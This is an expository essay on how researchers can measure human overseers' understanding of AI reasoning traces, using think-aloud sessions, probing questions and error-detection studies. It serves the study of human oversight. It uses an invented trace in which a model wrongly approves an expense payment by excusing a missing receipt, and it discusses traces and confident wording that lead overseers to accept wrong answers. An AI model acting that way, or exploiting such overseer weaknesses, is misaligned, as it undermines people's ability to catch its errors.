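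Hoffman and colleagues recommend collecting a confidence rating and a free-text explanation with every prediction. The explanations help reveal interpretations the test's designers did not foresee, but someone has to analyse them, so the test loses much of its speed.

### Catching errors in the model's work

Finding mistakes is closer to an overseer's job than predicting or summarising. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 129 undergraduates to check solutions to grade-school maths problems, and analysed results from 125 after excluding four whose times were implausibly short or long. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats and had to say whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

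| Format | Correct or incorrect? | Wrong step found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simplified computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram linking the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The percentages in the first column are less impressive than they look because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who marked every solution "incorrect" without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any group. The step scores are safer evidence, since the solutions had between four and seven steps and a guess would usually miss. But the paper reports an identical test statistic for accuracy, finding the step and response time. Three different outcomes are very unlikely to produce the same value, so the overall significance tests need checking.

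Another difficulty is that undergraduates can do grade-school maths. A student can find the wrong step by solving the problem independently and looking for the first number that differs, without following the model's reasoning. The task measures checking, which is valuable, but it may not show whether students understood the reasoning they read.

In another study with a similar aim, better presentation did not improve checking. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested a format that divides a model's reasoning into self-contained steps, each with its goal, premises and result. Participants checked four maths answers, two right and two wrong, and could send the model feedback on any mistake. They rated the new format easier to use and more useful than ordinary reasoning, but they judged 62% of the answers correctly with it and 68%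 with the ordinary format. Among people who recognised at least one mistake, feedback led to a corrected answer 36% of the time with the new format and 60% with the ordinary one. Both differences favoured the ordinary format, but neither was statistically significant.

Schröppel's study recruited 122 people, then excluded 25 for failing attention checks and 36 for repeatedly copying text. If those were all different people, 61 would remain, but the analysis has 80. The numbers add up only if 19 people both failed attention checks and repeatedly copied text, which the paper does not mention.

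Several differences could account for the conflicting results. Zhou and colleagues used planted errors, while Schröppel used the model's own mistakes, which may be harder to spot. Schröppel's format also made the reasoning about three times as long. Neither study can show which of these differences mattered.

Some errors are harder to spot than others, whatever the format. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed 800 online workers one piece of reasoning each, about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had altered some of the reasoning by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, 69% of people said yes when it had a contradiction and 66% when it had an invented detail, but only 39% when a step was missing.

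The 39% figure overstates detection, because about 16% of people also reported an error in the unaltered reasoning. Participants did not have to say what the error was, so some of those who reported one when something had been omitted may have been objecting to something else. Confident phrases such as "without doubt" cut the odds of reporting an error by roughly 40% compared with neutral wording, but barely changed agreement or trust.

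Omissions are a particular concern for oversight. Every statement in the expense trace about the limit, the receipt and the note is true, but the payment should be stopped because there is no confirmation from a manager. An overseer looking for false statements may never check for that confirmation.

### Whether understanding leads to better decisions

The case for measuring understanding rests on the idea that overseers who understand more will decide better. That is plausible, but these studies offer little direct support for it because few recorded both comprehension and decisions for the same person and text. Felder and colleagues did, but their problems were too easy to reveal a link. In each version, 16 or 17 of the 18 participants judged the model's answer correctly, whether or not they had understood its strategy.

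Palod and colleagues made the decision much harder. They gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which the participants had the background to follow but probably not to solve. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong. The reported accuracy figures for the five groups of 25 people imply the following acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
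|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, and they were as accurate as the group who saw both sides. This doesn't fit the paper's abstract, which calls both traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative". The description fits one-sided explanations better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about five points. But each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so a gap of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be chance. The study therefore doesn't establish whether traces mislead people or help them.

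Other studies give better examples of trust without accuracy. Palod and colleagues cite two of them. Bansal and others found that explanations increased people's agreement with an AI's recommendations whether or not the recommendations were correct, and Kim and others found something similar for language models. In Park and colleagues' moral scenarios, trust in the system correlated strongly with agreement with its verdict (0.82, where 1 would be perfect), and people who trusted it more were less likely to have reported an error. A correlation can't show which came first, though. Agreeing with the verdict may make people less likely to look for errors, or noticing an error may make them less likely to agree.

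In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who had time to investigate. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a first opinion, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, then researched online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was usually but not always right; its actual accuracy was 75%. Half of them also received the model's suggestions for what to look up.

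The suggestions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. A comparison group of ten people who had no AI help also scored 73%. Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants may have found support for one of the model's claims and taken it as support for the conclusion.

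An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 192 people and GPT-3.5, had one encouraging result. In an exploratory comparison, participants who first read arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions where the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The models in both experiments date from 2023, and a current model that is wrong less often would give people even fewer chances to practice doubting it.

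These experiments measured participants' decisions but not their understanding, so they cannot show that understanding doesn't help. In one of the Lojban questions, GPT-4 argued that one sentence meant "can only cry" and the other "can only scream", so the first was the better translation. Without a dictionary, even a participant who understood this argument perfectly would have to rely on GPT-4 for what the words mean.

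To test whether people's reading of a trace affects their decisions, a study would need to record both for each person on the same cases. In some of those cases, the model should be wrong, and the trace, together with the rules and files available to the overseer, should contain enough information to reveal the error. If people who read such traces correctly still approve the output, the problem lies in their knowledge, incentives or deference to the model. If they approve it mainly when they have misread the trace, that is a reason to help people read traces more accurately.

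### The belief behind the score

A prediction test gives the same mark to two overseers who wrongly predict that the model would approve the 480-dollar claim without the manager's note. One may think that being under the limit was enough. The other may have taken "I can excuse the missing receipt" to mean that the model routinely excuses missing receipts. Telling them that the limit had little effect would correct only the first overseer.

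Correct answers can be just as ambiguous. An overseer might correctly identify the step that excuses the missing receipt as the faulty one, but do so because she believes that no missing receipt can ever be excused. The rules allow an exception when a manager confirms the amount, so she may later reject a valid claim.

Participants can reach a correct answer in very different ways, as an experiment with GPT-3.5 by Recchia and colleagues shows. In 72 cases, a participant answered correctly although the model had given the wrong answer when asked directly beforehand. Judged by score alone, all 72 would count as successes of human oversight. The researchers read the conversations and the participants' notes on their reasoning, and found that in 20 cases the model had simply argued for the right answer this time. Four people had apparently entered the opposite of what they meant, six had learned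 nothing useful from the model, one had consulted an outside source against the rules, and one already knew the answer. In the remaining 40 cases, the participant had drawn contradictions out of the model, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both.

So only a little over half of the correct answers reflected the skill the experiment was designed to detect, and the researchers knew this only because they had a record of what people did and thought. Interviews could supply such a record for people reading traces, including beliefs that no quiz writer anticipated. The record's value would depend on how accurately people can report what they took a text to mean.

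## Having overseers think aloud

People think aloud when they say their thoughts while doing a task, without explaining them. An overseer would talk while reading a trace and deciding what to do, and a researcher would later compare her words with the answer key. She would report each thought as she had it, so she would have little time to forget it or tidy it up.

### Running a session

In Gordon Willis's 1999 how-to guide for survey interviewers, which grew out of a CDC training manual, the interviewer only reads out the survey question, listens, and says "tell me what you're thinking" if the person pauses. Most people find thinking aloud unnatural, so they practise first. In Willis's warm-up, they picture their home, count its windows, and say what they are seeing and thinking as they count. Some people never learn to do it and simply answer the questions.

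Counting windows gives people practice at talking but not at talking while they read. An overseer study could add a second warm-up with a short trace on an unrelated subject, such as choosing a train. It should not involve receipts or approvals, which would hint at what the researcher is looking for. The instructions for the real task might then be:

> Work through this claim as you would at your desk, and decide whether to release the payment. Say whatever comes into your head as you go. You don't need to explain it or give reasons. If you go quiet, I'll remind you to keep talking.

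The overseer should have the claim file and the company rules on hand, as she would at work. The interviewer should avoid "good", "are you sure?" and anything else that reveals how she is doing.

Reminders can be very plain. In *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking* (Choi and Arguello, 2026), the moderator said only "please keep talking" when someone had been silent for too long. With enough practice, people seldom need reminders. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) gave participants a whole training session beforehand and then had to prompt them only about once every 50 problems.

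The researcher should record sound and screen together, because the coder can't interpret an "okay" without knowing which step the overseer was looking at. Showing the steps one at a time would make the step easier to identify, but it would also stop the overseer from skimming ahead or looking back. Some overseers will read the trace out word for word, which shows how far they have got but not what they think it means.

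### What people can report

The rule against asking for reasons comes from a theory that the psychologists Ericsson and Simon set out in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). People can put into words what is in their working memory, the small store that holds whatever they are attending to, but how much extra work this takes depends on what the researcher asks for. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels, shown here with invented examples from the expense claim.

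| Level | What the speaker has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voice a thought that is already in words | "No receipt." |
| 2 | Put a thought that is not in words, such as an image, into words | Describing where the manager's signature usually goes on the form |
| 3 | Pick out certain kinds of thought, or work out something she was not attending to | Saying why she trusts the manager's note |

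According to the theory, reports at the first two levels may slow people down but do not change the course of their thinking. A Level 3 report can change it, because the speaker has to bring in new information. If the interviewer asks the overseer why she trusts the note, she may look at it again and notice that it contains nothing about the amount. She has then corrected a misreading that she would have acted on in her normal work.

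The theory also implies that people cannot report automatic processes, which leave little or nothing in working memory. Conrad, Blair and Tracy, in *Verbal Reports Are Data!*, give the example of someone lost in Paris who sees the Eiffel Tower, finds it on a map and plans a route to the Louvre. That person could describe these steps but not how they recognised the tower. Similarly, a survey respondent who simply knows that she has never had an allergic reaction to medication has no memory search to describe. Conrad and colleagues point out that without a report the researcher has no data on the process, and so can't conclude that it went well.

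The theory predicts that an overseer reading a trace should be able to report her deliberate actions, such as comparing 480 with 500, looking up the receipt rule or going back to an earlier step. She should also be able to report an instant impression that a step "makes sense", but not what produced it. Most misreadings of short, fluent sentences probably come from such impressions.

Thinking aloud can still catch some of these misreadings, because the result of an automatic process may reach working memory even though the process does not. If an overseer misreads the note and says "so the manager's approved it", the recording captures her error, but it doesn't if she says only "okay". The method will therefore probably miss many misreadings, so a transcript without any is weak evidence that the overseer understood the trace.

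Silence is hard to interpret too. *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students' Think-Aloud Protocols* notes that a long pause can mean either that the task is demanding or that the person is doing it automatically.

Thinking aloud can reveal differences between answers that would get the same score. *Tell Us What You Really Think* used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. One asks what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place, and many people are tempted to say first. In two studies with 201 people, signs of reflection accompanied most but not all of the correct answers and a minority of the tempting wrong ones.

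### An overseer reads the expense claim

The following transcript is invented. The overseer is reading the four-step trace in which the model excuses a missing receipt because of a manager's note.

| Step on screen | What she says | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Under the limit | "Four-eighty, limit's five hundred. Fine." | She compared the two figures | Whether she thinks this is why the model approved the claim |
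| 2. No receipt | "No receipt. Hmm, we normally need one." | She noticed the problem and remembered a rule | Whether she knows the exception to the rule |
| 3. Manager's note | "Client visit... okay, so the manager's signed it off." | She probably takes the note as some kind of approval | Whether she thinks the manager confirmed the amount |
| 3, after nine seconds of silence and a reminder | "Just looking back at the number." | She returned to a figure | Which figure, and what she wanted to check |
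| 4. Approve | "Yeah, makes sense. I'll release it." | Her decision conflicts with the answer key | What "makes sense" rests on |

The overseer's words "signed it off" are useful because they add something to the trace, which describes the note only as explaining the purpose of the purchase. The transcript doesn't show what she meant by them. She may believe that the manager confirmed the 480 dollars, which would be a clear misreading, or she may mean that the manager vouched for the client visit and not know that the rules require more.

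She also never mentions what she thinks caused the model to approve the claim. The answer key covers this, because experiments on the model showed that the note mattered far more than the limit. But she can decide whether to pay without forming a view about the cause, in which case the transcript won't contain one. Thinking aloud is therefore better for learning how overseers interpret the text and reach a decision than for learning which step they think influenced the model. To learn that, a researcher will usually have to ask, and the overseer may form a view only when she hears the question.

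### Invented reasons

The best-known criticism of verbal reports came from the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in 1977. According to Ericsson and Simon's summary of the work, people in a variety of settings who explained their actions afterwards were no better than outside observers at identifying what in the situation had determined their behaviour. If an observer can do as well, the person's account may be just a plausible theory about people in general.

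Ericsson and Simon did not dispute those results. They argued that the researchers had asked for information that participants never attended to, so the participants had to infer an answer. Questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" have a similar effect when asked after a long series of trials, because few people can remember the individual trials and many will answer from a general theory instead.

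They also suggest how to tell a good report from a poor one. If a researcher asks people whether they solved a problem by breaking it into subgoals, a "yes" proves little, since people can say it without remembering anything. If someone immediately names particular subgoals that fit the problem and the other evidence, the answer most likely came from memory. By the same standard, "I checked it against the rules" is poor evidence about an overseer, and much weaker than "It says the manager has to confirm the amount, and I can't see that here."

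This reply defends reports of what people were thinking, but not reports of why they preferred one thing to another. Conrad and colleagues cite experiments in which voters' preferences depended largely on how much they had seen of a candidate and which party their parents supported. Most voters would probably give other reasons if asked to think aloud. An overseer who says "I trusted it because the reasoning was thorough" might be in the same position. Park and colleagues found that confident wording made readers less likely to report errors, and few people would name that as their reason for trusting a trace.

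### Talking during the task or straight after it

An overseer could also read the trace in silence and report her thoughts as soon as she has decided. She then doesn't have to do two things at once, but she must rely on her memory. Willis's CDC-based guide warns that people who no longer remember what they were thinking may make up an explanation.

Russo and colleagues compared the two approaches with 24 students on mental addition, anagrams, choices between gambles, and visual pattern puzzles. When students reported afterwards with only their answers in front of them, they made between 25% and 74% fewer statements than students who talked during the task, apparently because they had forgotten some of their thoughts. When they could see the original problem again, they said more, but some of it was probably reconstruction. On the addition problems, they made an average of 13.3 statements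 afterwards, compared with 10.1 from students who talked as they worked. The paper's text describes this 32% change as a decrease, but its table shows an increase, which strengthens the case that students were working the sums out again. Alternatively, students who talked while adding may have been too busy to mention everything.

The same problem would affect overseers. If the researcher shows an overseer the trace again to jog her memory, she can reread it, perhaps more carefully than the first time. The overseer should report first from memory and then with the trace in view, and the coder should keep the two reports separate.

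Studies of websites and other products give more reason to rely on memory. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) reviewed 29 articles containing 42 comparisons between talking during a task and talking afterwards. People took longer over the task when they talked during it, but the whole session took longer when they talked afterwards. Those who talked afterwards also offered more explanations and design recommendations, which help improve a website but are less useful for finding out how a person first read a sentence.

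Hertzum also cites an eye-tracking study in which 88% of the screen elements people mentioned afterwards matched what they had looked at, and only 3% were things they had not looked at. This suggests that people remember where they looked, but it is little evidence of how they interpreted what they saw. An overseer can look straight at the manager's note, remember doing so, and still have misread it. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* points out that eye movements alone can't show even whether a reader is summarising or comparing.

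For most overseer studies, talking during the task is better because the researcher wants the overseer's first interpretation, which a second look can erase. Reporting afterwards suits short traces and studies that need realistic reading times.

### Whether talking changes the reading

Reactivity occurs when having to report on a task changes how someone performs it. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) summarises the broadest evidence, a meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011). On average, performance did not change when people only voiced their current thoughts, but it improved when researchers asked for more, such as explanations. Both results fit Ericsson and Simon's theory, though Ericsson worked on both the theory and the meta-analysis.

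An average can hide effects in opposite directions. In the experiment by Russo and colleagues, talking during the task raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the gambles and lowered it by 14 on the addition problems, but there was no significant difference over all four tasks. The theory implied that talking could change accuracy on the pattern puzzles but not on the gambles, yet accuracy changed on the gambles and not on the puzzles. Each of these figures comes from only six students, although each student solved 45 problems. Double and Birney report another study, using pattern puzzles of the same kind, in which talking left younger adults' scores unchanged but raised older adults' scores by an average of 11 IQ points.

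Russo and colleagues tentatively suggest that talking interferes with adding three-digit numbers because it competes for the memory needed to hold partial results. They also suggest that people may take fewer shortcuts in the tedious work of figuring out which gamble pays more when someone is listening. Both explanations also apply to an overseer reading a trace. She has to remember that there was no receipt while she reads about the note, and she knows that a researcher will hear her mistakes. Talking might therefore make her perform worse or better, and nobody can say in advance which.

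Asking people for reasons can also make their judgments worse. Conrad and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who only rated strawberry jams agreed closely with experts, while people who first wrote down the reasons for their preferences agreed with them much less. This is another argument against asking "why?" while someone is still deciding, although writing down reasons is different from thinking aloud.

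Choi and Arguello had 44 university employees think aloud while learning about gut health online for half an hour, then asked how it had affected them. The answers described 14 kinds of benefit and seven kinds of harm, some of them contradictory. Eight people said that talking divided their attention, while five said that it helped them focus. Five said that it made them check their comprehension, one of whom wrote that speaking aloud helped to "test my own understanding". These are people's own theories about what affected them, the kind of report Nisbett and Wilson distrusted, and the study had no silent group for comparison. But if talking does prompt people to check their comprehension, an overseer who does so only because she is talking will seem from her transcript to understand more than she does in her everyday work.

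### Measuring reactivity with a silent group

A researcher can test whether thinking aloud changes the results by randomly assigning overseers to do the task either aloud or in silence. Both groups read the same traces, with the same files and time limits, and the researcher compares how often they decide correctly and how long they take. The traces should include some claims that overseers ought to pay and some that they ought to hold, so that overseers don't appear accurate just because they are cautious. Both groups can also answer the same questions about what the traces meant, after the final decision so that the questions can't affect it.

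The only difference between the groups should be whether the overseers think aloud. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of medical diagnosis, acknowledges that its groups also differed in another way. Its physicians thought aloud on the telephone with a researcher, while the comparison group entered ratings online, so any difference in results might have come from the talking or from the researcher's presence. Silent overseers should therefore also have an interviewer in the room, even if the interviewer does nothing.

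Comparing separate studies gives even weaker evidence. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy* concludes that thinking aloud did not affect performance, because average scores on shared questions were similar (54% and 58%) in two studies, only one of which used it. But the two groups might have differed in other ways, and a nonsignificant difference does not show that there was no effect.

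The comparison also needs many more people than interviews normally do. If a proportion *p*₁ of *n*₁ silent overseers and a proportion *p*₂ of *n*₂ talking overseers decide correctly, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about

1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

Suppose 60% of the silent group and 75% of the talking group correctly hold a payment. With 40 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points, so the 15-point difference could be chance. With 200 in each, the margin falls to about nine points, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. With 200 silent and 20 talking overseers, the margin is still about 20 points, so the study needs more people who talk, though the researcher need not transcribe what all of them say. Having each person judge several claims also helps, but less than adding the same number of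 judgements from new people.

If the talking group makes better decisions, the transcripts probably understate how often overseers misread traces in ordinary work. If it makes worse decisions, having to talk may have caused some of the recorded misreadings. Equal scores are reassuring but not conclusive, since talking can change how people reach a decision without changing how often they are right.

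This check is still needed when overseers read silently and report afterwards. Russo and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes changed even when people reported only afterwards, perhaps because they knew they would have to report.

### Think-aloud studies of AI explanations

Researchers have used thinking aloud with AI explanations mainly to improve an experiment or a display. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) used it to pretest the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*. Participants saw a claim, an AI system's verdict on it, the system's certainty, an explanation and two evidence documents. In the first version, they had to say whether the claim was true or false, with no time limit.

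After three sessions, the researchers saw that people were concentrating on the evidence and often ignoring the AI system, which they didn't need to answer the question. A score would have hidden this, because someone could get the answer right without ever looking at the explanation. The researchers changed the choice to "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research" and added a limit of five minutes per claim. The next two participants paid more attention to the system. The sessions don't show which change worked, because both were made at once and only two people tried them.

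The five participants also identified claims that were too vague or too familiar, and they often asked where the evidence came from. Warren and colleagues did not want to name the sources, so they told the 208 participants in the main experiment to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Participants still commonly complained about the missing sources, and some tried to guess a document's reliability from its format or its use of statistics. The researchers had correctly identified the problem in the pretest, but they did not test whether the new instruction solved it.

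Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, studied how people look for errors in reasoning traces. Their preliminary online survey of nine experienced users found that some first judge whether the model's plan is reasonable, some look for key assumptions, and some treat repetition as a sign of trouble. The researchers then built a display that marks suspected errors and shows how the steps depend on one another, and encouraged 16 people to think aloud while using it.

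One participant, reading an answer about a baseball player, noticed that the model first gave a statistic with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established. A score for finding the wrong step would not have shown that he noticed this change. Another participant, a mathematics student, saw that the model expressed uncertainty after making errors and concluded that it was trying to correct itself.

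Chen and colleagues present the student's interpretation as a finding about the model, but they had no independent record of what the trace meant or what had influenced the answer. The student also relied on the display's error marks, and in a separate test against human judgements, only about 31% of the sentences the system flagged were real errors. Her observation that calculation steps went wrong most often might therefore reflect the error detector's behaviour more than the model's. With an answer key, the researchers could have checked whether she had understood the trace or had built a convincing story from unreliable marks.

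## Asking overseers probing questions

The overseer who thought aloud about the expense claim said that the manager had "signed it off". Nothing else in the transcript shows what she meant, but an interviewer could have asked her. Interviewers can use probes even when there is no survey question to test. As Cibelli Hibben and de Jong note, researchers also use cognitive interviews to test instructions and consent forms, which people read and act on much as an overseer does with a trace. The difficulty is asking the overseer what she thought without suggesting an answer.

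### Kinds of probe

The table pairs survey probes with ones invented for the expense claim. The wording of the survey probes comes from Willis's CDC-based guide and the studies discussed below.

| Kind | Survey example | Oversight example |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted: written beforehand | "What does the term 'outpatient' mean to you?" | "What does the trace tell you about the manager's note?" |
| Improvised: made up in the session | "Why don't you know how to answer it?" | "What did you mean by 'signed it off'?" |
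| During the task | "How sure are you of your answer?", after each question | "What do you take from this step?", before she decides |
| After the task | "How do you remember this?", after the whole questionnaire | "What did you take from the third step?", after she decides |
| General | "How did you arrive at that answer?" | "What did you go on when you decided?" |
| About one phrase | "What, to you, is 'vigorous exercise'?" | "What does 'excuse the missing receipt' mean here?" |
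| Non-directive: suggests no interpretation | "Who were you picturing doing the judging?" | "What part, if any, did the note play?" |
| Directive: names one interpretation | "Did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?" | "Did you see that the note decided it?" |
| Conditional: asked only after a sign of difficulty | "You took some time to answer; can you tell me why?" | "You stopped at the third step. What were you thinking?" |

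A probe can belong to several categories at once. For example, "What does the trace tell you about the manager's note?" is scripted and non-directive, and the interviewer could ask it during the task or afterwards.

Willis recommends mixing scripted and improvised probes. Scripts help inexperienced interviewers and keep the interviews comparable, but the most productive probes often arise from something the person has just said. Comparability matters a great deal for an oversight study because a team can't say how many of its overseers misread the third step if it asked only some of them about it.

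Willis's guide generally favours probing straight after each answer, while the thought is fresh. It makes an exception for questionnaires that people fill in by themselves, because probing at the end better shows how they manage unaided. An overseer also reads alone, and a question about the note before she decides could change her decision. The interviewer should therefore wait until she has decided on a claim, then probe before she moves on to the next. She will expect probes from the second claim onwards, so the team should vary the order of the claims from person to person.

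### When the probe names an interpretation

Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, tested whether directive probes make people report interpretations they never had. They ran the experiment during a real pretest of a health survey in Chicago, with interviews in English and Spanish. They wrote one directive and one non-directive probe for each of 45 questions about family, gender roles and personal beliefs. Each person answered 30 or 33 questions, because some were only for men or only for women.

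The researchers randomly assigned each person to either directive or non-directive probes. After the person answered a question and reported their thinking, the interviewer read out the probe. The researchers transcribed and analysed a random 67 of the 123 interviews, 41 with directive probes and 26 with non-directive ones.

One question was how important it is that people be judged by their own actions and not by those of their relatives. For the directive probe, the interviewer asked whether the person had thought primarily about the judgments of strangers. The researchers picked strangers because they expected people to picture family or acquaintances. They chose unlikely interpretations for all the directive probes, so most people should have said no. For the non-directive probe, the interviewer asked who the person had pictured doing the judging, and could read out a list of possibilities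 if the person was stuck.

The table gives the average share of probes to which people responded in each way.

| Response | Directive probes | Non-directive probes |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the unlikely interpretation alone | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| Gave it together with another | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Gave a different interpretation | 13.3% | 74.1% |
| Said no and offered nothing else | 41.6% | Not applicable |

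The coders could not classify the other 3.1% of responses to non-directive probes.

The size of the effect depends on whether partial agreement counts. People who heard the unlikely interpretation accepted it as their only one about four times as often as people in the other group volunteered it (38.6% against 9.6%). Including partial agreement lowers the ratio to about two (45.2% against 22.8%). The paper's regression, which adjusts for education, age and ethnicity, implies a ratio of about 3.4 for this combined count. The abstract's "over five times" matches none of these ratios. The abstract seems to have swapped the ratio for the unlikely interpretation with the one for different interpretations, which people volunteered about 5.6 times as often when the probe was open.

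These figures also allow a rough estimate of false alarms, which are misreadings that an interviewer records but the person never had. If people in the directive group held the unlikely interpretations as often as the other group volunteered them, then 22.4 of the 45.2 percentage points, or about half of their agreements, were false alarms. If only sole interpretations count, the proportion is three quarters.

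One objection is that the two groups had different tasks. Recognising an interpretation when someone describes it is easier than recalling it unaided, so people given open probes may have held the unlikely interpretations and forgotten them. Conrad and colleagues reply that the probe came too soon after the question for much forgetting. That is convincing about forgetting, but people can also answer an open question incompletely. Someone who had thought of both family members and strangers might mention only family members. This could explain part of the gap. It explains the sole agreements less well, because many of the directive probes asked whether people had thought "only" or "primarily" of the unlikely interpretation.

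Education made a large difference in the directive group, where people without a bachelor's degree agreed fully or partly with 53% of the probes, against 31% for graduates. With open probes, the two education groups volunteered the same interpretations at similar rates, 21% and 26%. The researchers think people agree to save effort. They had also expected Latino participants to agree more, because earlier surveys had linked agreement to a cultural value placed on being pleasant, but they did not find this. However, they had only ten non-Latino white participants for comparison and no records of who conducted each interview.

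For graduates, then, the directive probes raised the combined figure by only five points. This is little reassurance for a team whose overseers all have degrees, because an overseer interviewed about her own work wants to look competent and so has more reason to agree than a survey respondent does.

### Giving away the correct reading

A false alarm in a survey pretest can lead researchers to rewrite a question that was fine. In an oversight study, a directive probe can also make an overseer seem to have understood the model's reasoning when she hadn't.

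Suppose an overseer believes that the model approved an expense claim because it was under the limit, when in fact a note decided it. If the interviewer asks, "Did you see that the note decided it?", she may say yes because it is the easy answer. Or she may reread the trace because of the question and only then understand the note's role, which the question was meant to test. The interviewer can't tell either "yes" from that of someone who had seen it all along, and her answers to later questions about the note will reflect what she has just learned.

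If the interviewer asks, "Did you think it passed because it was under the limit?", an overseer with no view about the cause may agree. The study then records a misreading that the interviewer suggested.

Conrad and colleagues suspect that people would agree even more readily with plausible interpretations than with the strange ones in their experiment. Both the correct reading of a trace and the misreadings a team would think to ask about are usually plausible. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in overseers.

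Willis's guide suggests listing all the reasonable possibilities instead of naming one. For example, a survey interviewer might ask whether the person thought of physicians only or of any health professional. This is fairer, but in an oversight study the list has to include the correct answer. An overseer who is asked "Did the note give the purpose, the amount or both?" learns that the amount might be missing. It is better to use such lists only when someone can't answer the open question, as Conrad and colleagues did, and to analyse those replies separately.

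### Waiting for signs of difficulty

Interviewers can also avoid suggesting anything by waiting to probe until the person shows signs of trouble. In *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews*, Conrad and Blair (2004) trained four interviewers to probe only if someone reported a difficulty, fell silent for a long time or spoke haltingly. The interviewer then described what had happened and asked about it. Conrad and Blair reasoned that pressing people who have nothing to report can lead them to embellish. These interviewers found fewer problems than colleagues who probed as they liked, but coders agreed more often about those problems.

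*Inside the Black Box*, by Garas, Blair and Conrad, gives further evidence against probing without a sign of trouble. It analysed 20 survey interviews in which experienced interviewers asked 987 probes. Four judges examined each of 55 cases in which a respondent described a problem after a probe. At least one judge accepted that the problem was real in 23 of the 29 cases (79%) where the respondent had shown some sign of it before the probe, and in 14 of the 26 (54%) where there had been no sign. The samples are small, and the difference is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance.

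One of their transcripts shows how an open probe can go wrong. A respondent said that getting AIDS was an "extremely serious" threat to health, which was a perfectly good answer. When the interviewer asked what he thought the question meant, he replied that he was "kind of confused maybe", and that it might depend on the person's size, health and age. The interviewer then suggested that the question was about the chances of dying or how fast the illness progresses, and the respondent said "Mmhm". The problem the interviewer noted down was largely in the interviewer's own words.

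Garas and colleagues suggest that this happens because people in ordinary conversation don't question an answer that satisfied them, so a respondent who hears a follow-up may conclude that something was wrong and look for a problem to report.

Conditional probes avoid this, but they have a serious drawback for studying overseers, because someone who misreads a step confidently shows no sign of trouble. In the invented think-aloud session, the overseer fell silent for nine seconds at the third step, so an interviewer following the conditional rule would have asked about it. A more fluent colleague could read "signed off" into the same step, say "fine" and release the payment without a pause, giving the interviewer no reason to ask her anything. Garas and colleagues acknowledge that a respondent can have a problem without showing it, but they chose to study visible problems.

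The judges' scepticism also matters less when there is an answer key. The judges had to decide from the conversation alone whether the respondent's account of a problem was believable. A coder with an answer key can check the overseer's answers against it, whether or not she reports a problem. If she says that the manager confirmed the 480 dollars, her reply conflicts with the key.

It therefore makes sense to use scripted, non-directive probes and to ask them of every overseer, including those who seem to have understood. If the interviewer asked about the note only when someone had misread it, the question would be a hint. The interviewer can say at the start, "I'll ask the same questions about every claim, whatever you decide." Some of the claims should be sound, such as one where the manager's note does confirm the amount. If overseers start doubting that claim too, the probes are probably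 causing the doubt.

Conditional probes are still useful for clarifying a reply. Conrad and colleagues accept even a direct question when it is meant to confirm something the respondent has already said or implied. With an overseer, it is safer to repeat her own words and ask what she meant, because asking "Do you mean that the manager confirmed the amount?" would introduce the missing fact.

### What "wait" and "let me verify" tell a reader

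Reasoning traces contain many phrases that sound like a person thinking, such as "wait." A person who says "wait" has usually noticed something, but the word is weaker evidence that a model has. The answer key therefore has to allow for the possibility that the model noticed nothing.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, gave models the opening steps of maths solutions, once with every step correct and once with an arithmetic error added, and checked whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. One version of the open model OLMo-3 wrote "wait" after 73.7% of the passages with an error and 25.4% of those without. Before reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards correct answers, the same model did so after 47.1% and 19.9%, respectively. So "wait" is associated with errors, but how useful it is to a reader as a sign of one depends on the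 version of the model.

It also depends on how common errors are. If one passage in twenty contained an error, the share of "waits" that followed an error in the later version would be

0.05 × 0.737 / (0.05 × 0.737 + 0.95 × 0.254) ≈ 0.13

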